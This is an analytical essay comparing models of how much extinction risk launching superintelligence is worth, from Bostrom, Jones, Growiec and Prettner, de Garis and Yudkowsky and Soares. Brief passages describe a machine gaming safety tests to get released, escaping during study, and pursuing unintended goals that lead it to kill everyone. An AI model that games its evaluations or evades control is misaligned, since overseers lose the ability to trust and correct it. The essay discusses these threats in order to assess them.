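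Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as this one. The 1,400 years after a launch are then worth only about 33 present years, and the 40 years without one are worth 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, discounting lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97% to about 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on people caring as much about a year of life a thousand years away as about the next one.

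A better life after the launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, waiting for a safer launch could improve people's chances of reaching it. With 3% discounting and 10% safety progress, no improvement in life, however large, justifies launching immediately when the risk is above about 34%. Discounting can also favor launching sooner, the opposite of its earlier effect, if life after the launch is much better than life now, because impatient people want that better life sooner.

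Risk aversion matters because most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom models this aversion by making the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. A thousand extra years are then worth less to someone who already has a thousand than to someone who has ten.

A power of 0.74 still describes someone quite willing to take risks. With 40 years left, this person would accept a coin toss between immediate death and about 102 more years. If only years of life count, and future years aren't discounted, they would accept a risk of up to about 93% to launch now rather than never. A more cautious person, with a power of 0.1, would accept the coin toss only if winning meant about 41,000 more years, and their limit for launching is 30%. The evidence for 0.74 comes from studies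 of how people value life in health care, and nobody has ever had to choose between 40 years and 1,400.

Bostrom also considers what he calls the "full cup" view, that a life is more or less complete at seventy and living much longer adds little. He accepts that this view would justify a much later launch, but he suspects people hold it because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. These patients evidently valued even difficult years, which is some evidence that they would welcome another ten years, but weaker evidence that they would welcome another thousand.

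Bostrom concludes that these complications don't overturn his basic result. That is fair when safety research makes steady progress. In all four versions of the model, a person facing a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait about seven to eleven years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the answer ranges from launching today to waiting 29 years. Nobody knows the starting risk or the rate of progress, so the model can't supply a launch date and is more useful for showing which facts would matter.

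### Why pause near the end

So far the model assumes that researchers make progress at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic because, until a highly capable machine exists, researchers have to practise on weaker ones and guess what will carry over. Once they have that machine, they can study it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to be rapid at first and then to slow as they solve the easier problems.

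In one scenario, the machine already exists and researchers reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 50%, it falls to about 35% in the first four months and 26% by the end of the following year. The best time to launch is at that point, after a pause of 1.3 years, because another year of research would reduce the risk by only about 1.3 percentage points, while 2.5% of people in the model would die during that year. Across eight such scenarios, the best pause is usually between a few months and a few years.

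This is why Bostrom favours moving quickly early in development and pausing briefly near the end, rather than pausing for a long time now. In another scenario, superintelligence is ten years away, the risk starts at 50%, and researchers reduce it by 5% a year. Developers who waited the ten years and then paused for 1.3 years would launch with a 16% risk. If they could build superintelligence at once, the best choice in the model would be to do so and pause for the same 1.3 years, even though they would then launch with a 26% risk.

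They would accept the extra ten percentage points of extinction risk to avoid ten years of ordinary deaths. In the model, 22% of people die in that time, but at the present death rate only about 8% would. If the model used the present rate and kept Bostrom's discounting and risk aversion, the two plans would be almost equally good. So the case for hurrying at the start is weaker than the case for pausing at the end.

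The case for pausing assumes a burst of progress that no one has measured. The model also puts all of the danger at the moment of launch. But a machine able to kill everyone after its release might also be able to escape while researchers were studying it, which would make the pause itself dangerous. Bostrom recognises that the launch may be gradual, but thinks the same trade-offs would apply.

The best length for a pause also depends on what else happens during it. Bostrom worries that machines just short of superintelligence could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons, which would be a reason for a shorter pause. A treatment for ageing that didn't need superintelligence would be a reason for a longer one. If people became confident that such a treatment would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, he thinks they might reasonably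 wait fifty years to launch superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive.

Finally, Bostrom supposes that people can learn how dangerous the machine is by testing it. At first they think the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Researchers run a new test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and the machine's chance of failing equals its current risk. A test at the very start would lower the average estimate from 50% to about 20% if the machine passed, and raise it to about 80% if it failed.

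When tests are available, the best plan changes from a fixed launch date to a rule of launching soon if the results are good and continuing to work if they are bad. In one scenario, this raises the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk. People are better off on average in both scenarios.

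Bostrom admits that tests this crude can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are also useful only if dangerous machines fail them more often than safe ones. A machine that understood the test and wanted to be released would try to pass, so a good result would be weak evidence of safety. The rule is sensible, but it works only if the people in charge have honest tests and are willing to act on bad results.

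### Would people really get 1,400 years?

One forum reader thought the model's 1,400-year lifespan was arbitrary, and another complained that Bostrom hardly considers the chance of curing ageing without superintelligence. He does study what happens if death rates fall before the launch, but he doesn't estimate how likely this is. Other readers asked why he ignores cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later doctors can revive them.

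Bostrom replied in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that progress in cryonics, or better still in longevity medicine, would be a good reason to wait longer. But he noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that research on ageing has been slow. If people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, he thinks the person-affecting view would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace".

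Doubts about the lifespan weaken his simplest result less than one might expect. Suppose there is only a one in ten chance that a safe superintelligence delivers the 1,400 years, and otherwise people get their usual 40. A successful launch then gives people 176 years on average, and the highest risk worth taking is still 77%. But combining this doubt with a 3% discount rate lowers the limit to about 7%.

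The model also assumes that the worst result of a launch is a quick death. One reader feared that powerful people would use obedient machines to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch always led to an outcome as bad as 1,400 years of good life would be good, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to about 49%. Most failures would presumably not be that bad, but some could be, and the model leaves them out.

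### A deal that kills 97% of people

Another forum reader based an objection on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of everyone dying could stand more generally for the expected share of people who die. On this reading, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent in the simplest model to the certainty of killing 97% of people. So the reader proposed a deal in which 97% of people die today and the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would call this deal horrible, but it is acceptable under the model because people would still live for 42 years on average.

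The reader then argued that a launch with a 97% risk is even worse than the horrible deal, because the deal's survivors could have children and rebuild, whereas a failed launch leaves nobody. So anyone who gives even a little weight to future generations should prefer the deal.

Bostrom answered that he meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk was acceptable. He added that his later models include some of what the first leaves out. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing a random group of people and allowing technology to advance. The deal would also leave people with very unequal lives, even if a fair lottery gave them equal chances.

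The later models did not satisfy the reader, because they also imply that people should launch at high risks. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people in the Appendix A model launch when the risk is still 32%. In expected deaths, that is equivalent to killing about a third of humanity so that the rest can live longer.

Bostrom is right that the cases differ, though not mainly for the reasons he gives. Launching a superintelligence is an act, so it is hard to describe it as merely allowing technology to advance. Few egalitarians would think it an improvement for everyone to die together, even though the outcome is equal. The more important difference is that in a launch, nobody is killed in order to give someone else a longer life. The same event may save or kill each person, as a risky vaccine might. That makes a launch less like murder, but it does not answer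 the reader's point that extinction also prevents everything that would have come afterwards.

The same reader worried that people following the model would never launch. If the model's answer was to wait three years, they could run it again a year later for everyone then alive and get three years again. This objection fails because the answer depends on the current risk, which is lower after a year of research, so the remaining wait is shorter. Bostrom does worry that people might procrastinate anyway, like a swimmer who keeps deciding to get into the cold water in a minute.

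### What people want besides a long life

Most of the anger at the paper was about the interests it leaves out. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that ordinary people want things that a count of good years doesn't capture, such as happy lives for their children, a world they understand, and the world's survival. A person-affecting view can include these wishes, because existing people have them.

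Bostrom accepts that people care about their children, who have longer to live and can wait for superintelligence, but replies that people also care about their parents, who can't. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel. He has less of an answer about the wish that the world should go on, which he says belongs in a study of how to minimise extinction risk. But he doesn't have to postpone it under the person-affecting view, because people alive today have this wish. For example, a grandmother might rather die at eighty than gamble with the survival of humanity, and the model leaves out that preference.

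Giving even a little weight to such wishes makes the recommended wait much longer. The reader who found the error in Bostrom's table also supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a purely selfish person does best to wait eight months, which gives 1,120 years of life on average. Giving up a tenth of this allows a wait of eleven years, which would lower the risk at launch from 19% to about 6% and still leave people with an average of 1,008 years.

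Life expectancy changes slowly around the best date, so a longer wait reduces it only slightly. In the same example, waiting five years instead of eight months lowers life expectancy by about 2% and cuts the risk of extinction from 19% to 12%. Even selfish people therefore have little reason to insist on the model's exact date, and anyone who cares at all about what happens after they die has a good reason to wait longer.

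One reader thought the approach absurd because, by its logic, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim hope of immortality. That isn't quite right, because even the simplest model requires roughly a 3% chance of success, which no alchemist's elixir had. But if medieval people had found an elixir with a 5% chance of working and a 95% chance of killing everyone, then under that model they should all have drunk it. Most people alive now will be glad that medieval people never had that choice.

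### What Bostrom recommends

Besides future generations, Bostrom's working paper sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, including the moral status of digital minds, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and dealings with aliens. He thinks these are important but harder to analyse. He also assumes that someone can choose the launch date, when in reality nobody has full control over it and an attempt to impose a pause could backfire. For these reasons, he writes, the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

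He nevertheless offers a motto for readers who want a practical conclusion, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards highly capable AI and then being ready to slow down before releasing it. He doesn't always repeat his assumptions. The paper's conclusion says that surgery is the appropriate comparison, without adding that this holds only if we leave future generations out. The paper on his website says it is "clear" that people will live longer on average if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, whereas the forum version says only that this is "plausible".

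The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his views about AI, finds this infuriating. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", a tactic in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that Bostrom has only calculated what follows from one moral view. Häggström also blames him for choosing to publish this calculation now and leaving the one about future generations for later, since humanity may not survive that long.

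Häggström also doubts that the model describes what people want. He expects that the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. An enthusiast could reply that such people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström objects to this paternalism when everyone might die as a result. He adds that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

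Bostrom had already answered much of this on the forum, where Kulveit made a similar complaint. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or claim to endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, like a party in a parliament, and that it is worth finding out how that party would vote. He compared the surgery case to advising a patient, who can make the final decision but still want someone else to work out the odds.

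This is a reasonable defence of writing the paper. Philosophers often study one consideration at a time, and many people want superintelligence because they or their parents are going to die, so it is useful to know how much that reason can justify. It is a weaker defence of the motto, which advises everyone on the basis of that one consideration. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and the motto without the assumptions behind them, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

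## Accepting risk when future generations count

Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves out future generations, but he made a well-known argument about them in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). That argument begins with a case for hurrying. Stars are burning with nobody there to use their energy. An advanced civilisation could use it to support enormous numbers of people living good lives, but those people won't exist until the civilisation does.

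He estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, a region of space that includes our galaxy and, by his count, about 10¹³ stars. He assumes that computers built around a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then hold

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated people at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he also makes an estimate with only biological humans, 10¹⁰ of them around each star. The loss is then over ten trillion lives a second, still far more people than have ever lived.

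Bostrom thinks this is an argument for developing technology safely rather than as fast as possible, because a delay loses a small part of the future and extinction loses all of it. Suppose the future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it, which is as much as cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save on average. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom says that a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth a delay of over ten million years. People can realistically speed up or delay technological development by only years or decades, so he concludes that a utilitarian should minimise the risk and hardly worry about the delay.

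The population figures cancel out of this comparison, so the conclusion doesn't depend on them. It does require a long future whose distant years count about as much as the next one. Bostrom says the argument still holds with some discounting, but the discount rate has to be low. At 3% a year, the whole future is worth only about 33 present years, so reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only four months.

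The title phrase originally referred to the loss from delay, but other writers now usually use it to mean the loss from extinction, according to the forum entry *Astronomical waste*.

Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument should be willing to wait a very long time for superintelligence, but probably not to refuse it forever, so the argument fits neither of de Garis's two answers. Bostrom defines "existential risk" as the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. A ban on superintelligence that kept people on one planet forever could therefore count as an existential catastrophe. A century-long ban would take up one ten-millionth of a billion-year future, a trivial loss for any real gain in safety.

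The 2003 paper also has a short section on the person-affecting view. Bostrom writes that if nobody now alive could live to see the colonisation of space, sudden extinction would deprive six billion people of about forty years of life each, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. But if some of them might live that long, they have a reason to want technology quickly and must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age. Bostrom's 2026 paper quantifies this trade-off, so it was less of a change in his view than it seemed.

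### How low the risk has to go

People who want to live as long as possible should launch superintelligence when the risk falls to *m*/(*m* + *r*), where *m* is the yearly chance that a person dies and *r* is the yearly rate at which research reduces the risk. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's whole future can use the same formula, but *m* is then the yearly background risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or some other catastrophe before the launch. Ordinary deaths during the wait don't count toward this *m* because other people are born, so those deaths don't end humanity's future.

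If that risk is 0.1% and *r* is 10%, the threshold is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 1%,

compared with 20% when *m* was 2.5%. Both rates are only illustrations. A background risk of 0.1% a year comes to nearly 10% a century, which may be much too high or too low, and nobody has measured how fast research reduces the danger.

Suppose the risk from launching is 50% today. People who follow the 20% threshold wait about nine years, while those who follow the 1% threshold wait about 39. Humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is 50% if people launch at once, 79% if they wait nine years and 95% if they wait 39. But most people now over fifty would die during the longer wait. On an impersonal view, their deaths are a loss, but a much smaller one than the loss of everything that could come later.

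A higher background risk is a reason to hurry. At 1% a year, the threshold is 9% and the wait falls to 17 years. But this reasoning depends on superintelligence removing that risk. If it removed only half of a 0.1% background risk, the threshold would fall to about 0.5%. If it removed none, survival would not be a reason to launch, though people might still do so for a better future.

The formula's threshold rises as safety research slows. If *r* is only 0.1%, the threshold is 50%, and if *r* is zero, people should launch immediately unless extinction is certain. At a constant background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity lasts a thousand years on average, so even a 1% chance of lasting a billion years is better. This reasoning holds only if the background risk never falls and the research never restarts. If launching now carried a 50% risk, waiting a century would be worthwhile given slightly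 more than a one in ten chance that researchers would practically eliminate the risk by then. A decade of poor progress in safety research is therefore not enough to justify such a dangerous launch.

How quickly the risk falls also depends on when people pause development to work on it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares early and late pauses of the same length. In a late pause, researchers have stronger models, which can make safety research more productive, and their findings have less time to go out of date. But a late pause leaves the earlier stages of development unprotected. In one example, a developer with a twelve-month lead spends all of it on a pause and moves its research computing to safety, which makes safety knowledge grow 2.16 times as fast as usual. The paper's point that pausing first isn't always best is compatible with a 1% threshold, which limits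 the risk at launch but doesn't specify when to do the safety work.

### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Superintelligence might also make people very rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk this wealth would justify. He imagines a planner who maximizes expected welfare and chooses how long to run an AI. Each year it runs, consumption grows by 10% and there is a 1% chance that everyone dies.

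The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the loss from another 1% risk of death then equals the gain from 10% more consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, a ratio of roughly six. The ratio rises as people get richer, since another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

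How much risk the planner accepts depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accepts a one in three chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, the welfare from a year of life is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Welfare is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become. The planner then stops the AI after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% risk of extinction.

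If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never switches the AI on in either case, because the growth is worth the risk only until the ratio reaches five, and it is already six. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

He also points out that poorer people have more to gain from such a gamble. With γ at 2, someone living on half the American average would want to run the AI for over eleven years and accept an 11% risk of extinction. A single planner has to overrule either that person or the average American, who would accept only a 4% risk.

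In a second model, the planner chooses once between using AI forever and never using it, and any extinction happens immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and each person has a 1% yearly chance of dying. The table shows the highest risk of extinction the planner would accept.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
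|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% for infinite consumption is easy to check. With γ at 2, infinite consumption raises welfare from 6 to 7, so it would be worth a one-in-seven risk if consumption would otherwise stay at today's level. But ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk falls to one in fourteen.

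Longer lives change the answer much more than riches do, because a person can spend only so much in a day, while a second century of life adds as many days as the first. Jones's conclusion therefore resembles Bostrom's surgery argument, even though Jones's planner also counts people who haven't been born.

His most surprising result is that counting those people more can raise the highest acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, if AI doesn't affect health, discounting the future less lowers the limit from 7.1% to 3.1%, and the limit falls to zero as the discounting disappears. If AI also halves the death rate, discounting the future less raises the limit from 30.4% to 91.2%. Future generations would have more to lose from extinction, but they would also benefit most from longer lives.

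This result assumes that the choice is between building the AI now and never building it. A planner who refuses the AI denies better medicine to every generation that will ever live. Suppose people could instead get the same medicine a century later from a much safer machine. Over the next million years, they would lose only one ten-thousandth of the benefit, and avoiding that loss couldn't justify anything like a 91% risk. Jones says his analysis leaves out the option of waiting while the risk can still be lowered, an option that anyone who cares about the distant future will find hard to ignore.

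### Later versions of the model

Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) summarises and extends Jones's paper. It lets ordinary growth continue after the planner switches the AI off, so stopping no longer means giving up all growth. When γ is close to 1, this cuts the best running time for the AI from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tries a six-month pause that reduces the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause does slightly more harm than good, because the planner gives less weight to wealth that arrives later, but in the best case it raises the value of the future by 3.27%.

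Growth justifies much less risk in the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025, revised April 2026). The model assumes that AI raises growth to 30% a year and that the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. The planner then accepts at most a 45% chance of immediate extinction if γ is 1, 0.28% if γ is 1.5, and about 0.001% if γ is 2. The paper's text misprints the 0.28% as 0.0028%.

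Those last two limits are probably too low. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the bare minimum for survival, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At that ratio, someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. People that far above the minimum already have nearly all the welfare that consumption can bring, so they would accept almost no risk to get more. If people consume a hundred times the minimum instead, the same formulas give limits of about 6% and 0.5%.

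Their planner would also accept *certain* extinction in exchange for 30% growth, provided it came no sooner than 196 years from now if γ is 1.5, or 42 years if γ is 1. At a 3% discount rate, the welfare of people living two centuries from now counts about 1/400 as much as ours. Economists often use such rates for roads and pensions, but a planner who uses one here nearly ignores the distant future. Growiec and Prettner note that without discounting, no temporary boom could make up for the end of humanity.

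### Spending money to lower the risk

People can also spend money to make superintelligence safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value American agencies place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. He adds that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

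Jones's main example has a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that even if the country cares only about people alive today, it should spend 15.8% of its output every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If it also gives future people as much total weight as people alive today, it should spend 29.5%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% when only people alive today count, though it is zero in a third of the simulations.

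The 15.8% figure is inconsistent with Jones's own value of life. It means spending about $134,000 per person over ten years for a cut in risk worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life, probably because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but income in ten-year periods. On his figures, if only present people count, even the first dollar spent would exceed its benefit unless the risk of extinction were above roughly 2.5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Large spending may well be right, then, but for a higher risk than the one in his example. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

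### Who belongs to the future?

All the impersonal calculations assume that people who may never exist have some claim on people who do. Someone who takes a strict person-affecting view can accept every number in *Astronomical Waste* and still deny that it is a loss if those future people never exist. The usual reply is Shiller's example, in which a warmer planet seems wrong even though it leaves nobody worse off.

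Counting future generations raises its own difficulties. If the aim is to maximise total welfare, a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller and very happy one, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". Growiec and Prettner point out that switching to average welfare isn't safe either, because a machine that maximised the average might keep the population small, perhaps by killing people.

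Giving possible people a small weight changes almost nothing unless their total weight is limited. If each counts for a millionth of a living person, Bostrom's estimate of 10²³ biological humans still counts for 10¹⁷ living people, more than ten million times the present population. Jones limits the total by counting one extra population. With such a limit, present people's interests can still affect the decision, but the choice of limit is arbitrary.

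Whether digital minds count as people matters even more. Bostrom's estimate of how many people could live in the future is a thousand trillion times larger with simulated people than with biological ones. Houlden shows that, in the simple model, population growth of 1% a year would cancel a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Software is easy to copy, so if digital minds count, the population could grow fast enough that the planner might never have a reason to switch the AI off.

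Let *s* be the share of the future's value that survives in the machines if they kill everyone and carry on. The highest acceptable risk is then the earlier threshold divided by 1 − *s*. If nine tenths of the value survives, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%, and if all of it survives, there is no limit. But in the earlier made-up example, machines that had just killed everyone had only a one in fifty chance of being worthy, so *s* is about 0.02 and the threshold stays at about 1%.

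### Tiny chances and unknown ones

When the possible gain is large enough, even a tiny chance of it can outweigh everything else. With 10³⁸ lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion trillion saves 10¹⁴ lives on average, over ten thousand times the number of people alive. Someone who simply adds up expected lives should let all eight billion of us die to achieve that reduction. De Garis counts one artilect as 10²⁴ people, which leads to the same conclusion, and anyone who accepts the first calculation can object only to his numbers.

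One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but nobody has a convincing reason for choosing one threshold over another. The case against a 10% risk doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, since people take one-in-ten risks seriously every day.

The size of the future causes a more practical problem in politics. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that the appeal to future generations goes too far, because it would require reducing the risk of catastrophe even when that demands extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They say democratic governments can't follow such a rule, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention. This is a good reason not to base public policy on the value of 10³⁸ lives, but it doesn't show that those lives are worth nothing. A voter who cares about future generations can still ask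 for a longer wait than cost-benefit analysis would recommend.

Nobody knows the probability of extinction either. The surveyed researchers were estimating the chance of something that has never happened, so they have no track record to support their estimates. This uncertainty can change the decision. In Jones's simple model with γ at 1, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best plan from running the AI for 40 years to never starting it.

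But uncertainty about the risk doesn't always affect the decision. Suppose the chance that launching now kills everyone is known only to be between 2% and 50%. A person who compares life expectancy if superintelligence is launched now with life expectancy if it is never launched would launch at any risk in that range, because the limit is 97%. A person with the 1% threshold would wait at any risk in the range. A more precise estimate within the range wouldn't change either decision, since the two disagree about what is at stake.

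The table applies different valuations to the same 10% risk. Where people can wait, it assumes research reduces the risk by 10% a year unless otherwise noted.

| What counts | Highest risk worth taking | Decision at a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people alive today, now or never | 97% | Launch |
| The same, with the option to wait and a 2.5% death rate | 20% | Launch |
| The same, with the present death rate of 0.8% | 7% | Wait about 3 years |
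| Humanity's whole future, with a 0.1% background risk | 1% | Wait about 23 years |
| The same, with no progress on safety | Anything short of certainty | Launch |
| The same, if the machines that replace us are just as good | No limit | Launch |
| 10% growth, now or never, γ at 2 | 4.9% | Refuse |
| 10% growth and half the death rate, now or never, γ at 2 | 29% | Launch |

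## Precautionary arguments against building

Bostrom and Jones weigh a risk of extinction against what people might gain by taking it, but de Garis's Terrans refuse to make that comparison. In his 2001 draft, de Garis expects them to be horrified when Cosmists start asking how small the risk would have to be to count as "acceptable".

Terrans consider the survival of the species "non-negotiable", so they think no benefit could justify risking it. They also argue that nobody can calculate the risk, because nobody can predict how an artilect will behave, and that it might turn out to be large. They conclude that the only way to be certain of zero risk is never to build artilects. By de Garis's own account, though, this would remove only the risk from artilects that humans build. He thinks other civilisations have almost certainly built artilects already, and those could arrive here whatever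 humanity decides.

### The Terran case without the slant

De Garis admits that he chose the names of the camps to favour his own side, noting the "power in labels". He associates the Cosmists with the cosmos and awe, and the Terrans with one planet, an "inward looking" attitude and fear. He has the Terrans argue from an evolved fear of anything unfamiliar, and say that it hardly matters whether the fear is well founded, since a fear that billions of people feel makes their lives worse. This is a weak reason for a ban, because reassurance could also cure an unfounded fear. He also shifts from survival to power when he says that Terrans want humans to remain "the dominant species", but a person can insist that humans survive without caring whether they stay dominant.

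Eight billion people have lives they want to continue, and most of them want the world to go on after they die. Extinction would end all of that, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Anyone who wants to risk extinction by building superintelligence therefore owes everybody else a very good reason, and their case is weaker if they admit they can't say how large the risk is. Someone who hopes humanity will reach the stars could accept this argument too.

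De Garis's Terrans undermine their case by proposing to kill the Cosmists. He compares this to shooting a burglar who has started killing your family. But the burglar is already killing people, while a Cosmist may never hurt anyone, and the police could arrest him instead. In the 2008 paper, de Garis adds that the Terrans must strike first, before the machines become too capable to defeat. He forecasts that this would start a war that kills billions, so people who regard human survival as non-negotiable have more reason than anyone not to start it.

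De Garis expected about nine in ten people in his lecture audiences to vote against building artilects, his term for godlike machines, but the audiences usually split roughly in half. The result is surprising, even though people who attend such a talk aren't typical and their votes have no consequences.

### Joy and relinquishment

Bill Joy reached a similar conclusion, though his argument did not involve a war. In his 2000 essay, Joy argued that nuclear weapons at least require rare materials and large installations, whereas robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology mainly require knowledge. He added that the products of these technologies might copy themselves and keep spreading, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Guarding materials would therefore not be enough, and people would have to limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge, which Joy called relinquishment. Dixon, in *Manifest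 Technology*, reports that Joy wanted a broad public discussion and that he meant relinquishment to be voluntary.

A reply on the transhumanist site Extropy.org, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called Joy's idea unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had already thought hard about these technologies. The breadth of his proposal is certainly a problem, because genetic engineering also produces insulin and vaccines. Joy's best precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, but the United States continued other work in microbiology.

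A ban on superintelligence alone would be closer to that precedent. The physicist Michael Nielsen shares Joy's general worry in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (2024). He thinks scientists will probably one day discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He says he would leave this problem to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon, but superintelligence could bring such discoveries much sooner.

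### Almost certain doom, or one chance in ten

De Garis wrote that the chance of extermination "may be remote", but Yudkowsky and Soares think it is close to certain. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers grow modern AI rather than design it, and that training doesn't let them choose the machine's goals. They compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food, yet people invented sweeteners with almost no energy. A machine could likewise do well throughout its training and, once it had more options, pursue something nobody intended. Few of the goals it might have would require living humans, but Earth's matter and energy would be useful for nearly all of them. Because the failure would kill everyone, people couldn't learn from it.

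The step from unintended aims to lethal ones is the least secure. Goertzel's objection that engineers don't pick a mind at random from all possible minds applies here. Parents don't choose what their children will want either, and children rarely kill their parents, but no child has ever been much more capable than everyone else on Earth combined. MIRI (2026), the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, states the claim more carefully than the book's title does, saying that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI "using present methods". This leaves open whether other methods would also lead to catastrophe, and an outcome can be the most likely one without being nearly certain.

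If the book is right, arguing against building superintelligence doesn't require a precautionary principle. At a 99% risk of extinction, even Bostrom's simplest model favours not building it, since a 1% chance of 1,400 years of life averages 14 years, and people already have 40 years left. Bostrom remarks that on this view, creating superintelligence would be far worse than sentencing all of humanity to death. People sentenced to death in the United States live for about 22 more years on average, and only 16% of the sentences end in execution.

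Others make the more modest claim that even a 10% chance of extinction is too high. MIRI's own draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), argues that a 10% chance should be enough to make world leaders act. Evidence that the risk is 10% rather than 95% would refute the book but not the modest claim. But the modest claim also needs a moral argument, because someone who wants to maximize life expectancy, and who must launch superintelligence now or never, would accept a 10% risk.

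A government would also need to know what a ban would achieve. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) takes the book's central claim to be that building superintelligence causes catastrophe. It compares this with the broader claim needed for a decision, that a country should dismantle its system for developing frontier AI now, by treaty, to avoid a catastrophe. A person could accept the first claim but doubt that the treaty would work.

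The paper quotes a precautionary draft treaty. Its parties must prevent even work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because nobody knows how much further progress would produce it. MIRI's agreement rejects pausing later for the same reason, and favors conservative limits over the risk of overshooting. Bostrom would move quickly until superintelligence is close and then stop, which is a good plan only if people can tell how close it is.

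Yudkowsky and Soares, however, are not Terrans in de Garis's sense. Bostrom notes that although their proposed treaty has no end date, they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. They suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition. The word "premature" in the title of MIRI's agreement also leaves open the possibility of building later. A Cosmist willing to wait two hundred years might agree with most of their position.

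### A stake that nobody may offer

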